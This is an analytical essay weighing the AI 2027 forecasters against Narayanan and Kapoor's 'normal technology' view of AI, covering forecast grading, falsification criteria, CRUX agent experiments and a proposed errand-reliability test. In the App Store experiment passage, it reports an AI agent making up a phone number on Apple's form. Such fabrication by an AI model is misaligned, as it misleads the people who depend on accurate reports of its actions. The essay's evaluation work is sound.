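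The forecasters made a larger change on 10 November 2026, after METR estimated that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before. Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) forecast in *Q3.5 Timelines Update* that a superhuman AI researcher would probably arrive in 2027. A company would then rather rely on automated researchers alone than employ the world's best human researchers without any AI. Kokotajlo, the most bullish of the group, had previously given this a 50% chance of happening before 2029.

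This forecast doesn't belong in the table, because a superhuman AI researcher only has to be good at AI research. The forecasters have used several such milestones, including a "superhuman coder" and a slightly weaker "automated coder". The group defines each one, but a reader who sees only the headlines could easily think the forecasters had gone back to predicting strong AGI in 2027.

### When does updating become evasion?

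Changing a stated probability when evidence arrives is ordinary updating. A forecaster can also honestly move a predicted date back every year without changing any belief about AI. Suppose a forecaster thinks strong AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in any given year. The median arrival date is then about six and a half years away, and if strong AGI hasn't arrived by next year, the median will still be that far away. The forecast is also testable, because it implies only a 35% chance of ten years passing without strong AGI, and only a 12% chance of twenty.

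Repeated shifts become suspicious when outsiders can predict their direction. If a forecaster lowered the probability of strong AGI by 2030 every spring, and everyone knew it would fall again the next spring, the forecaster should already have lowered it further. Honest revisions should sometimes go the other way, as the AI Futures Project's did twice in 2026.

Kokotajlo's longer record also counts against the idea that his forecast date always stays the same distance away. In November 2020 he gave a 50% chance that AI would bring about a "point of no return" by 2030. In January 2026 his median for AGI was the end of 2030. The two events are not identical, but the expected wait fell from about ten years to five.

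Forecasters would also seem open to the same charge if their uncertainty never shrank. A member of the AI Futures Project told a reader that another year of data should, on average, make the group less uncertain about when AI will automate coding, "or else we're messing something up". He added that uncertainty could still grow if the date turned out to be further away.

The group's forecasts also depend heavily on personal judgement. In the discussion of their August forecasts, a reader noticed that Kokotajlo's median for AGI was less than two and a half years away, yet he and Lifland had come no closer to agreeing. One of the forecasters replied that this was somewhat concerning. The two men share a model and most of their evidence, which means much of the gap must come from how they interpret that evidence. This gives some support to Narayanan and Kapoor's objection to such forecasts.

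Their simplest model is easy to check, though. Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026), in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update*, estimate coding uplift, which is how many times faster software engineers at AI companies work because of AI. They assume that uplift minus one grows exponentially. In August 2026 Kokotajlo's estimates were:

- current uplift of 2, so uplift minus one is 1
- a doubling time of five months
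- uplift of 20 when AI can replace the engineers, so uplift minus one is 19

Going from 1 to 19 takes about 4.2 doublings, or 21 months, which gives a date of May 2028. If current uplift were only 1.2, the date would be about May 2029. With a doubling time of three and a half months, it would be November 2027.

Kokotajlo's figures also imply uplift of about 3 by January 2027 and 5 by June 2027. If careful studies found far less, he would have to change one of the three numbers to keep the forecast, and readers would see which one.

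Kokotajlo was struck that two other methods, based on revenue and on the length of coding tasks AI can complete, gave almost the same date. The agreement is weaker support than it looks, because the same few people chose the parameters for all three methods. They acknowledge that they may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views.

### How accurate has AI 2027 been?

In February 2026, the AI Futures Project graded its scenario's predictions for 2025. *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* (2026) gives each numerical prediction a pace, where 1 means that reality has moved as fast as the scenario and 0.5 means half as fast. The overall pace was about 0.65. The table shows some of the results and two from later in 2026.

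| Prediction | In *AI 2027* | What happened |
|---|---|---|
| Best score on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems | 85% by mid-2025 | 74.5% |
| Leading company's annualised revenue in 2025 | $18 billion | About $20 billion |
| Leading company valued at $500 billion | June 2025 | October 2025 |
| Leading company's lead over its rivals | 3 to 9 months | 0 to 2 months |
| Largest company's annualised revenue in September 2026 | $38 billion | About $65 billion |
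| China consolidates its AI projects | Mid-2026 | No sign by August 2026 |

The overall figure depends on how one combines the results. The authors averaged over categories so that seven predictions about computing power would not dominate the other eight. Averaging over the individual predictions would have given a more flattering 0.75.

An error in one of the forecasters' graphs caused a harder problem, because the graph showed faster growth than their model implied. METR measures how long a coding task can be, in human working time, before AI's success rate falls below 80%. That length grew 1.04 times as fast as the forecasters' 2025 model implied, but only 0.66 times as fast as their published graph showed. The forecasters reported both figures, but 0.66 is the fairer grade because readers in 2025 could see only the graph.

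In August 2026 the AI Futures Project raised the overall estimate to between 0.7 and 0.9. Some of the increase came from new data, but the group had also removed some older predictions from the calculation, including those about benchmarks in mid-2025. One of these was the SWE-bench prediction, which had been one of the scenario's clearest misses. There was a reason to leave out old predictions, since they may be poor evidence of how fast AI is moving now, but they still count when judging how good the forecasters are.

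The group faced a similar temptation over public attention to AI, which it called its biggest predictive error. The survey it had chosen showed no increase, although the group felt that people were paying more attention. In the comments on *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (2026), one of the forecasters suggested that they should perhaps have left public attention out, since AI doesn't improve faster or slower because the public notices it. That is true, but he made the suggestion after the prediction had failed, and he noted that leaving it out would have made their timelines shorter.

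A reader proposed grading public attention separately, which would keep the error on the record without letting it affect the dates. The reader also thought the authors' impression was biased because they mostly hear from people who already care about AI. One author accepted that others should trust the survey more than his impression.

### The dispute over 17%

Steve Newman objected in Second Thoughts that the overall grade hid the most important result. *AI 2027* depends on AI speeding up AI research, and Newman wrote that, by the authors' own figures, this speed-up was only 17% of what they had predicted. Benchmark scores and data centre construction had raised the average.

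Kokotajlo and Lifland replied that the 17% measured pace, not the size of the speed-up, and that it was low mainly because they had changed their estimate of where AI had started. Suppose, for example, that forecasters believe AI already makes research 10% faster, and predict that the figure will reach 22% within a year. A year later, they learn that it was 0% at the start and is now 12%. The speed-up has grown by 12 percentage points, as they predicted. But measured from their original estimate of 10%, it has grown by only 2 of the predicted 12 points, or 17%.

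The AI Futures Project had a good reason to revise the starting point. It explains that when it published *AI 2027*, METR had not yet released its randomised trial, in which experienced open-source programmers took longer on tasks when they were allowed to use AI. The project also kept the embarrassing 17% in its published grade. Newman thanked the project and corrected his post.

Their reply answers only part of the objection. If AI helped research less than they thought in 2025, it has further to go before it can automate the work, even if it is improving at the predicted speed. Lifland accepted that this was a relevant change of mind. He also called the uplift figure an educated guess, because nobody can observe it directly.

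By November, Lifland and colleagues had calculated from METR's findings that AI-driven acceleration was five months ahead of the scenario. The most important measure had gone from far behind schedule to ahead of it within nine months. Part of this change was real improvement, but its size also shows how uncertain the earlier estimates were.

### Better on technology than on society

Kokotajlo had tested his method once before, in his 2021 forecast *What 2026 Looks Like*. Astral Codex Ten's *Introducing AI 2027* says that a reader who didn't notice the forecast's date could take it for "a somewhat garbled but basically reasonable history" of the four years that followed. OpenAI hired Kokotajlo a year after he wrote the forecast.

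The social predictions, which Narayanan and Kapoor criticised in AI as Normal Technology, were less accurate than the technical ones. For example, Kokotajlo has acknowledged that AI propaganda has been less effective than he feared. When Newman used this against *AI 2027*, Kokotajlo pointed out that the error was in the 2021 story and that *AI 2027* had not predicted much propaganda by mid-2026.

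*AI 2027* has begun to show a similar pattern. It was mostly right about coding agents but wrong about Chinese policy and public attention. The forecasters' case for rapid transformation includes claims about what governments and armies will do with advanced AI, and their success in predicting software gives little reason to trust those claims.

Revenue is an exception, because it depends on people deciding to buy AI, and it has grown faster than the scenario predicted. Newman thinks the revenue is extraordinarily high for such a young technology but still lower than the benchmark scores would suggest. He takes the gap as a sign that businesses find AI hard to fit into their work. Both sides can therefore use revenue as evidence, since the short-timeline forecasters can cite its growth and Narayanan and Kapoor can cite the gap.

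In *Recent AI progress wasn't overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, Benjamin Todd (2026) compared a wider range of forecasts with 18 months of progress. He found that superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most. AI experts did better but also underestimated it, while the leaders of AI companies were slightly too optimistic. He ranks *AI 2027* among the most accurate forecasts.

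Some of the forecasts were far off. In a December 2024 survey, the median AI researcher expected AI to solve a famous open problem in mathematics, such as a Millennium Prize problem, in about 2054. Todd had given AI a 7% chance of solving one by the end of 2027. OpenAI published an AI solution to one in September 2026.

These results support the short-timeline forecasters over people who expected AI capability to stall. They are weaker evidence against Narayanan and Kapoor, who expect slow social change even if capability rises quickly. Todd says that he and most other forecasters expected no large effects on economic output or employment by now, and that there have been none. A more direct measure of diffusion is the share of work tasks done with AI assistance, which Todd gives as 5.7% by the end of 2025. That is above the 4% most forecasters had expected, but the great majority of tasks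 were still done without AI.

The charge of vagueness fits some other forecasters better than the AI Futures Project. Anthropic predicted powerful AI by early 2027, and Redwood Research's *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?* had to restate the prediction to make it falsifiable. Redwood gave the restated version about a 6% chance of coming true. It credited Anthropic for making a prediction at all, but wished the company had also said what it expected to happen before then.

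A precise forecast can still be hard to score. In Planned Obsolescence's *Hurtling through 2026* (2026), a forecaster graded ten predictions five months early. One was that AI would not be able to get a paper into a top mathematics journal in 2026. The forecaster first judged that events had refuted it, then found the case more ambiguous. Another prediction, about the length of software tasks that AI could complete, looked too cautious within two months.

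### Why slow change today doesn't count

The grades so far cover only the period before AI automates AI research. One reader of Second Thoughts described *AI 2027* as two stories, one in which progress continues normally until early 2027 and a second in which AI suddenly takes over most office work, and objected that the first does not imply the second. Even a perfect grade on the first story would leave the forecasters' most important claim untested.

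The forecasters also have a reason to disregard slow social change, because they expect AI to behave like a normal technology until it comes close to strong AGI. If growth and employment still look ordinary in 2029, they can say that AI has not yet automated research. They give economic news little weight, much as Narayanan and Kapoor do with news about capability.

Newman once wrote that the predictions of the two sorts of view "do not diverge" until strong AGI. Lifland objected that this would mean no evidence could favor one over the other before then. He expected plenty of evidence, though people would have to interpret it carefully, and he worried that many would not change their minds without an obvious sign. Newman changed the wording to say that the views do not diverge "much".

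Narayanan and Kapoor argue that limits outside AI may make society change slowly even if AI progresses fast, and in principle those limits could last indefinitely. The forecasters' excuse for slow change should no longer hold once AI automates AI research, which the AI Futures Project expected within two to ten years of 2025. After that, slow change would count heavily against them. Their excuse is therefore easier to test, provided they don't keep raising the standard for what counts as automated research.

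The forecasters could also explain away a failed prediction, because their definition of a superhuman AI researcher depends on what a company would prefer in an imaginary situation, and no company is likely to dismiss all its researchers to test it. If AI did nearly all of a company's research in 2028 without a dramatic acceleration, a forecaster could say that the few remaining people had been essential. The forecasters could rule this out by naming the companies and the evidence they would accept before the year begins.

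In August 2026 the AI Futures Project added a second condition to its forecasts. It now forecasts when milestones would arrive if AI advanced as fast as is technically feasible, for example without governments slowing it down. Its earlier documents had implied that the forecasts allowed for such slowdowns, but some of the forecasters had assumed they did not. The group announced the change and edited the documents to match.

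The November forecast assumes "no substantial deliberate slowdown", but its main statement does not define "substantial". The condition is reasonable, since a law that stopped AI research would not show that the research had been technically difficult. But it gives the forecasters an excuse similar to Narayanan and Kapoor's appeal to human choice, because either side could blame a failed prediction on what people decided to do. A sensible rule would limit the excuse to the length of the slowdown, so a six-month pause could explain a milestone that came six months late but not one that came five years late.

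### Which dated outcomes would count against each side?

The first, second and last rows below follow from what the two camps have published. The other two use a four-year limit that neither camp has adopted. That limit is twice the time that Lifland, in February 2026, expected between full coding automation and superintelligence.

| Deadline | Outcome | Would count against |
|---|---|---|
| End of 2027 | No superhuman AI researcher, without a substantial slowdown | The forecasters' dates |
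| November 2035 | No strong AGI, without a substantial slowdown | The forecasters' dates |
| Four years after AI automates AI research | AI has not moved far beyond top human experts | The forecasters' claim about self-improvement |
| Four years after AI automates AI research | AI has replaced most office workers | The normal-technology view's outside limits |
| November 2035 | A company has developed and deployed strong AGI | The normal-technology view |

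A missed forecast in 2027 would now count more against the forecasters than it would have when they published the scenario. One of them wrote in a comment on *My AI predictions for 2027* that *AI 2027* had been roughly his 80th percentile for speed, which means he gave events about a 20% chance of moving that fast. Suppose an observer thought he and a rival who was certain events would move more slowly were equally likely to be right. If events did move more slowly, the observer's confidence in the rival would rise only to 56%. If "probably" in the November forecast means 60%, the same calculation for a superhuman AI researcher puts confidence in the rival at 71% after a miss.

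Even then, a missed forecast would be weak evidence about how quickly society would change once the milestone arrived. Narayanan and Kapoor would gain more from being right about that than from the forecasters being wrong about 2027. If a superhuman AI researcher arrives in 2027, the four-year limit will run out in 2031, and by then at least one side should have to admit a serious error.

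## What measurements could tell the two views apart?

In July 2025, Kapoor and Thomas Larsen of the AI Futures Project joined a workshop hosted by the Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University. Participants spent two days looking for near-term questions on which the two camps strongly disagreed. They found none, which surprised everyone involved, according to the joint statement in Asterisk.

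Much of the AI news of the next few years, however striking, may therefore favour neither view. The useful measurements are the few for which the two camps predict different results.

*When AI Builds AI*, CSET's report on the workshop (Toner, Beers and colleagues, 2026), explains why new data may not settle the dispute in advance even then. People who expected slow progress pointed out that leading models struggled to operate a mouse and keyboard. People who expected fast progress could blame the software connecting the model to the computer, which developers would soon improve. Similarly, a rise in the share of research tasks that AI can do persuades only people who think the remaining tasks are similar. Others reply that AI has taken on the tasks that are easiest to specify and check, and will soon run out of them.

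Participants also had different pictures of what happens as AI takes over AI research:

- **Explosion:** AI does a growing share of the work, and research becomes ten, a hundred and then a thousand times as productive.
- **Fizzle:** AI's share grows, but each improvement yields too little to drive the next, and capability levels off early.
- **Amdahl's law:** AI speeds up some tasks, but the tasks it can't do limit the speed of the whole process.
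- **Expanding pie:** Progress keeps creating new kinds of work that only people can do.

A doubling in the pace of research fits all four. Suppose AI does 55% of the original work ten times as fast as people did, and the other 45% takes as long as before. The whole job then takes 0.45 + 0.055, or about half the original time. METR's estimate that Anthropic was improving its models about twice as fast as before therefore fits both a lasting bottleneck and the early part of an explosion.

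Measuring both the share of the original work that people still do and the speed of research would reveal more than either number alone. If people still did 20% of the original work at the old speed, research could go at most five times as fast. Research measured at ten times the old pace would show that this bottleneck had gone. To detect whether research is expanding to include new kinds of work, companies would also have to record which tasks their researchers do. Toner and colleagues propose tracking whether people keep taking on new kinds of work that AI can't yet do.

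### What both camps signed

The joint statement of November 2025 contains several predictions about the rest of the decade. Their wording varies a good deal in strength.

| Prediction | Strength | December 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| AI saturates nearly all current benchmarks by 2027 or 2028 | "Possible" | Open |
| AI still can't reliably book a flight at the end of 2029 | Would not be very surprising | Open |
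| The world looks basically the same in early 2029, and people still do most jobs | "Probably" | Open |
| AI can't independently discover new science in early 2029 | Expected | Wrong on a plain reading |
| Automating part of AI research speeds up the whole, but not dramatically | Expected before strong AGI | Disputable |

The two weakest predictions are almost impossible to refute. One is only that AI could saturate the benchmarks by 2028, which may have been true even if it doesn't happen. The other doesn't rule out agents booking flights perfectly in 2029, so that result would not contradict it.

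The benchmark prediction is at least specific, because it requires a single AI system to reach expert level on every test without special tuning. The camps thought this might happen even on ARC-AGI-3, a set of games without instructions. When the benchmark launched in March 2026, leading models scored about half a percent, according to MINT Research's *Evaluations and Measurement* (2026). In July, OpenAI reported that GPT-5.6 Sol scored 38.3% on the public games and estimated that the average human tester scored 48% on them.

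The same model had scored 13.3% when OpenAI ran it with the official settings, which discarded its private reasoning after every move. Keeping the reasoning and summarising old moves instead of deleting them nearly tripled the score. An observer could easily have mistaken the effect of the new settings for a large gain in capability.

The prediction about science failed in May 2026, more than two and a half years before the date in the joint statement, when an internal OpenAI model disproved the unit distance conjecture. Paul Erdős posed the conjecture in 1946, and it concerns how many pairs of points in a plane can lie exactly one unit apart. The Decoder reported in *OpenAI shifts the boundary of automated reasoning...* (May 2026) that nine outside mathematicians had verified the proof. AI has solved other famous problems since.

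The result is better treated as a failed prediction than as an exception, and it shows that both camps underestimated how soon AI would make discoveries. Either camp could answer that mathematics isn't science, or that the model wasn't independent because people had chosen the problem, but neither exception appears in the statement. The result doesn't favour one camp over the other, because both had signed the same statement.

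The shared prediction might have told the two views apart if each side had written down its own probability. Suppose the forecasters gave AI a 30% chance of such a discovery by early 2029, while Narayanan and Kapoor gave it 10%. Both could honestly sign a prediction that it would not happen, and the shared wording would hide their difference. But with separate probabilities on record, an observer who began with even odds between them would now be 75% confident that the forecasters were the better judges of capability.

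### An early warning for capable agents

The Holistic Agent Leaderboard tests AI agents on a shared set of benchmarks and reports the cost and accuracy of each run. In *AI as Normal Technology*, Narayanan and Kapoor proposed using it as the basis for an early warning system. A warning would mark the start of the years of adaptation that they expect to follow.

The weakness of this plan is that it relies on benchmarks. Eight months later, Kapoor, Kirgis and colleagues (2026) wrote in *Open-World Evaluations for Measuring Frontier AI Capabilities* that benchmark performance is poorly suited to early warning. Developers can train a model for any task specified precisely enough to benchmark, so a high score may exaggerate what the model can do elsewhere. A low score can also mislead, because a capable agent may fail when a website asks it to prove that it is human.

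They recommend adding open-world evaluations, in which researchers give an agent one long, messy task in a real setting and study its logs closely. People may help the agent past obstacles unrelated to the ability under test, as long as they record what they did. The aim is to find the most an agent can do with ample money and time, since other users may soon be able to do the same cheaply.

The group, which includes Narayanan, started a project called CRUX to run such tests. Princeton University says the group plans a new experiment every one or two months. For the first, the researchers asked an agent using Claude Opus 4.6 to build a simple iPhone app and publish it in Apple's App Store. The agent wrote a breathing-exercise app, published a privacy policy, completed Apple's forms and submitted the app in about 45 minutes, for $25. Apple took ten days to approve the app, and the agent spent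 about $975 checking on the review.

People stepped in five times. Four of these were due to Apple's rules or a crash in the supporting software, and only one was due to an error by the agent, which had lost the location of its login details. The logs also showed that the agent had made up a phone number for Apple's form. A pass-or-fail score would not have shown this, and it matters to anyone deciding whether to trust such an agent with a bank account.

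The result gives a starting date for measuring diffusion. Kapoor and colleagues warned Apple that agents might soon submit apps in large numbers, and Apple could count those submissions. If agents submitted most new apps within a year, the gap between capability and widespread use would have been very short in one lightly regulated business. Slow growth would be weaker evidence for the normal-technology view, because both camps expect it for now.

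A single run can't measure reliability, though, and the researchers acknowledge that luck can account for more of the difference between two runs than the choice of agent does.

### Can agents do open-ended research?

CRUX's second experiment, reported in *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?* (Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues, 2026), tested whether AI agents could do AI research on unpublished problems. The problems came from two papers that human researchers had submitted to a leading AI conference. One paper was about the personas of language models, and the other was about how to detect when new data no longer resemble the data a model learned from. Each agent had six days, $3,000 of model use and additional computing power for experiments.

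The human authors graded the agents' papers as conference reviewers would and gave them two and one out of six, both clear rejections. The agents had done all the engineering, including repairing rented computers and running hundreds of experiments, but their judgement was much worse. One planned to explore different ideas for 42 hours but settled on a method after five. When AI reviewers rejected their drafts, the agents added caveats instead of trying a new approach, and both finished with more than half of their model budget unspent.

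Before the runs, the team asked twelve of its members for predictions. Their median estimate was a 30% chance that a paper would earn at least a weak acceptance. Nine of the eleven who answered a question about engineering expected the agents to get stuck in errors they couldn't fix, which did not happen. Because the predictions were recorded, nobody could quietly revise them after the one about engineering proved too pessimistic.

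The forecasters have several reasons to question the result. There were only two papers, the reviewers knew AI had written them, and the team could not test Anthropic's strongest model. Members of the core team are known for doubting that self-improvement will soon lead to superintelligence, as the paper discloses. The team released the reviews and says it wants "adversarial collaborators" on future teams, according to MINT Research.

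More tests of this kind would put the forecasters at greater risk of being shown wrong than Narayanan and Kapoor. The AI Futures Project thinks a superhuman AI researcher will probably arrive in 2027, and such a researcher should be able to write papers that good reviewers accept. If agents failed most of twenty new tests at the end of 2027, the forecast would look wrong. If they passed, Narayanan could accept the result fairly easily, because he has said he is "very open" to rapid progress in judgement and creativity. He claims that the effects outside the company would still be gradual.

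The forecasters might also have an excuse if AI fails these tests. Kirgis and colleagues acknowledge that AI could speed up AI research without mastering open-ended questions, for example by improving models through a great many measurable steps. Failures in these tests would then matter much less, so a forecaster who believes this should say so before the next round.

This kind of measurement is new. In CSET's report, Toner and colleagues arrange research skills on a ladder, from engineering through running experiments to having ideas and setting strategy. In January 2026 they knew of no benchmarks for the top two rungs. They suggest that the time AI takes to climb the lower rungs may help predict when it will reach the top. They also list signs to look for inside companies, such as how much computing power goes to experiments that AI designed, but outsiders currently depend on what the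 companies choose to release.

### Newman's indicators

Around the start of 2025, Steve Newman of Second Thoughts listed signs the public could watch for. In *What Indicators Should We Watch to Disambiguate AGI Timelines?*, he described the slowest and fastest futures he could argue for and looked for early differences between them. He defined AGI as AI that could replace people in more than 95% of economic activity at a competitive cost. He expected that if AGI was only a few years away, there would be major progress on many of the signs in 2025 and on nearly all of them in 2026.

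That makes the list due for a check now. The table below covers four of its signs.

| Sign of a fast path | Evidence by late 2026 |
|---|---|
| Agents work independently for hours in open settings | Yes, for some kinds of work |
| Reasoning improves on problems without clear right answers | Weak in CRUX's research tests |
| AI keeps learning as it works | No improvement in a board-game test |
| Use spreads well beyond early adopters | AI helped with 5.7% of work tasks by the end of 2025 |

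In the board-game test, which Kirgis and colleagues cite, researchers at Epoch AI let three leading models keep notes on what they had learned, but the models played no better after 30 attempts. This result and the CRUX results predate the models of autumn 2026, so they may already be out of date.

This evidence does not show "more or less all" of the signs of the fast path. But the mixture of brilliant mathematics and poor research judgement fits both of Newman's futures. In the slow one, AI excels only at self-contained problems with clear answers. The fast one includes an "awkward intermediate period", when AI is superhuman at mathematics and coding but still can't set research agendas. During that period, AI companies run an enormous number of experiments and stumble on the breakthroughs they need. New techniques that came out of such experiments, especially ones that let AI learn continuously,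 would therefore be stronger evidence for the fast path than another famous proof.

Newman's list could also miss a fast path that needed no breakthrough. In the comments, one reader argued that AI might make researchers ten times as productive by doing fairly ordinary engineering quickly and cheaply, and gave this a 20% chance of happening by January 2027. Another replied that progress depends mainly on computing power and choosing the right ideas, so faster engineering might double researchers' productivity but would not multiply it by ten. A company could test this by recording how often its researchers are waiting for code, computing power or a good idea.

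Newman considered AI's effect on AI research the most important sign, but left it off the public list because he doubted outsiders could see it. METR's visit to Anthropic has since shown that outsiders can see part of it. He gave little weight on his list to slow adoption elsewhere, because companies could reach AGI while the rest of the economy lagged.

### Have the promised metrics appeared?

The two camps ended their joint statement by saying they were working together on metrics to tell their predicted futures apart before either arrived, and told readers to "stay tuned". Thirteen months later, they do not seem to have published a shared set. Larsen is an author of CSET's workshop report, and Narayanan and Kapoor help lead CRUX, but none of the *AI 2027* authors co-wrote either CRUX paper.

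A forecasting panel could fill part of the gap. The Forecasting Research Institute's Longitudinal Expert AI Panel asks 100 to 200 AI experts, economists and superforecasters for detailed predictions about AI over six months, a year and five years. Its questions include whether companies will say AI has slowed their hiring. 80,000 Hours' *Beyond benchmarks* reports that Cotra thinks recording people's predictions and worldviews and later checking who was right may be the most flexible forecasting tool now available. But a panel of many people can't commit either camp to a particular result.

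### A test that both camps could sign

The joint statement contains one disagreement about an everyday task, in a footnote to the prediction about booking flights. The forecasters think companies will fix the flaws that make agents fail at such tasks, plausibly within five years and probably within ten. Narayanan and Kapoor think it will likely take much longer.

One test of that difference is the prediction that, by 30 November 2030, at least one AI agent will carry out everyday online errands with serious errors in no more than one errand in a hundred.

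| Part of the test | Rule |
|---|---|
| Quantity | Completed errands and serious errors in 1,000 attempts |
| Threshold | At least 950 completed, with no more than 10 serious errors |
| Date | 30 November 2030 |
| Data source | New errands on ordinary live websites, with published logs |
| Judge | One evaluator chosen by each camp, and a chair both accept |

The errands would include booking travel, buying goods and arranging meetings. An agent would make a serious error if it got a date, destination, recipient or amount wrong, spent money without permission, invented personal details, or falsely reported success. The minimum of 950 completed errands would prevent an agent from passing by refusing anything difficult. A person would be allowed to clear a website's identity checks but not to help in any other way.

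A thousand errands are enough to separate good agents from mediocre ones. An agent that makes a serious error once in 200 errands would stay within the limit of ten serious errors about 99% of the time, while one that makes a serious error once in 50 would do so only about 1% of the time. But if twenty of these weaker agents entered, the chance that at least one passed by luck would be nearly one in five. The judges should therefore give any agent that passes a second set of 1,000 errands.

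Suppose the forecasters give the prediction a 45% chance and Narayanan and Kapoor give it 5%. These figures are illustrative but reasonable readings of "plausibly" and "much longer". An observer who started with even odds would be 90% confident in the forecasters' view of reliability after a pass, and 63% confident in Narayanan and Kapoor's after a failure. The judges could repeat the test in November 2035, when a failure would be stronger evidence against the forecasters' view because they expect the flaws to be gone by then.

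Annual trials would show before 2030 whether errors were falling fast enough. If the best agent made 160 serious errors in 2026, it would have to halve them every year to reach ten by 2030. If errors fell by only a tenth each year, there would still be about 105.

If an agent passed the test, Narayanan and Kapoor might say that it had learned from years of use by millions of people, as their theory requires. That could well be true, but they expected the learning to take much longer, so their forecast would still have been wrong. They could more reasonably say that passing a test doesn't change the economy. The test measures reliability, and adoption would have to be measured separately. Still, Narayanan could not dismiss the result, given what he told Cotra about assistants that work out of the box.

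The forecasters should give their probability beforehand, because otherwise they might respond to a failure by saying that "plausibly" never meant "probably". They might also say that AI companies had used their best systems for research instead of errands. To limit this excuse, the judges should accept unreleased agents and agents too expensive to sell. If no company entered a suitable agent, the judges should test the best ones on the market and accept the result. A government slowdown would extend the deadline only by the length of the slowdown.

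Both camps could complain that websites had blocked the agents, so the judges should choose sites that allow agents and publish the selection rules in advance. If Narayanan and Kapoor still refuse to give a probability, they could sign a statement that a pass in 2030 would show they were wrong about how long reliability takes.
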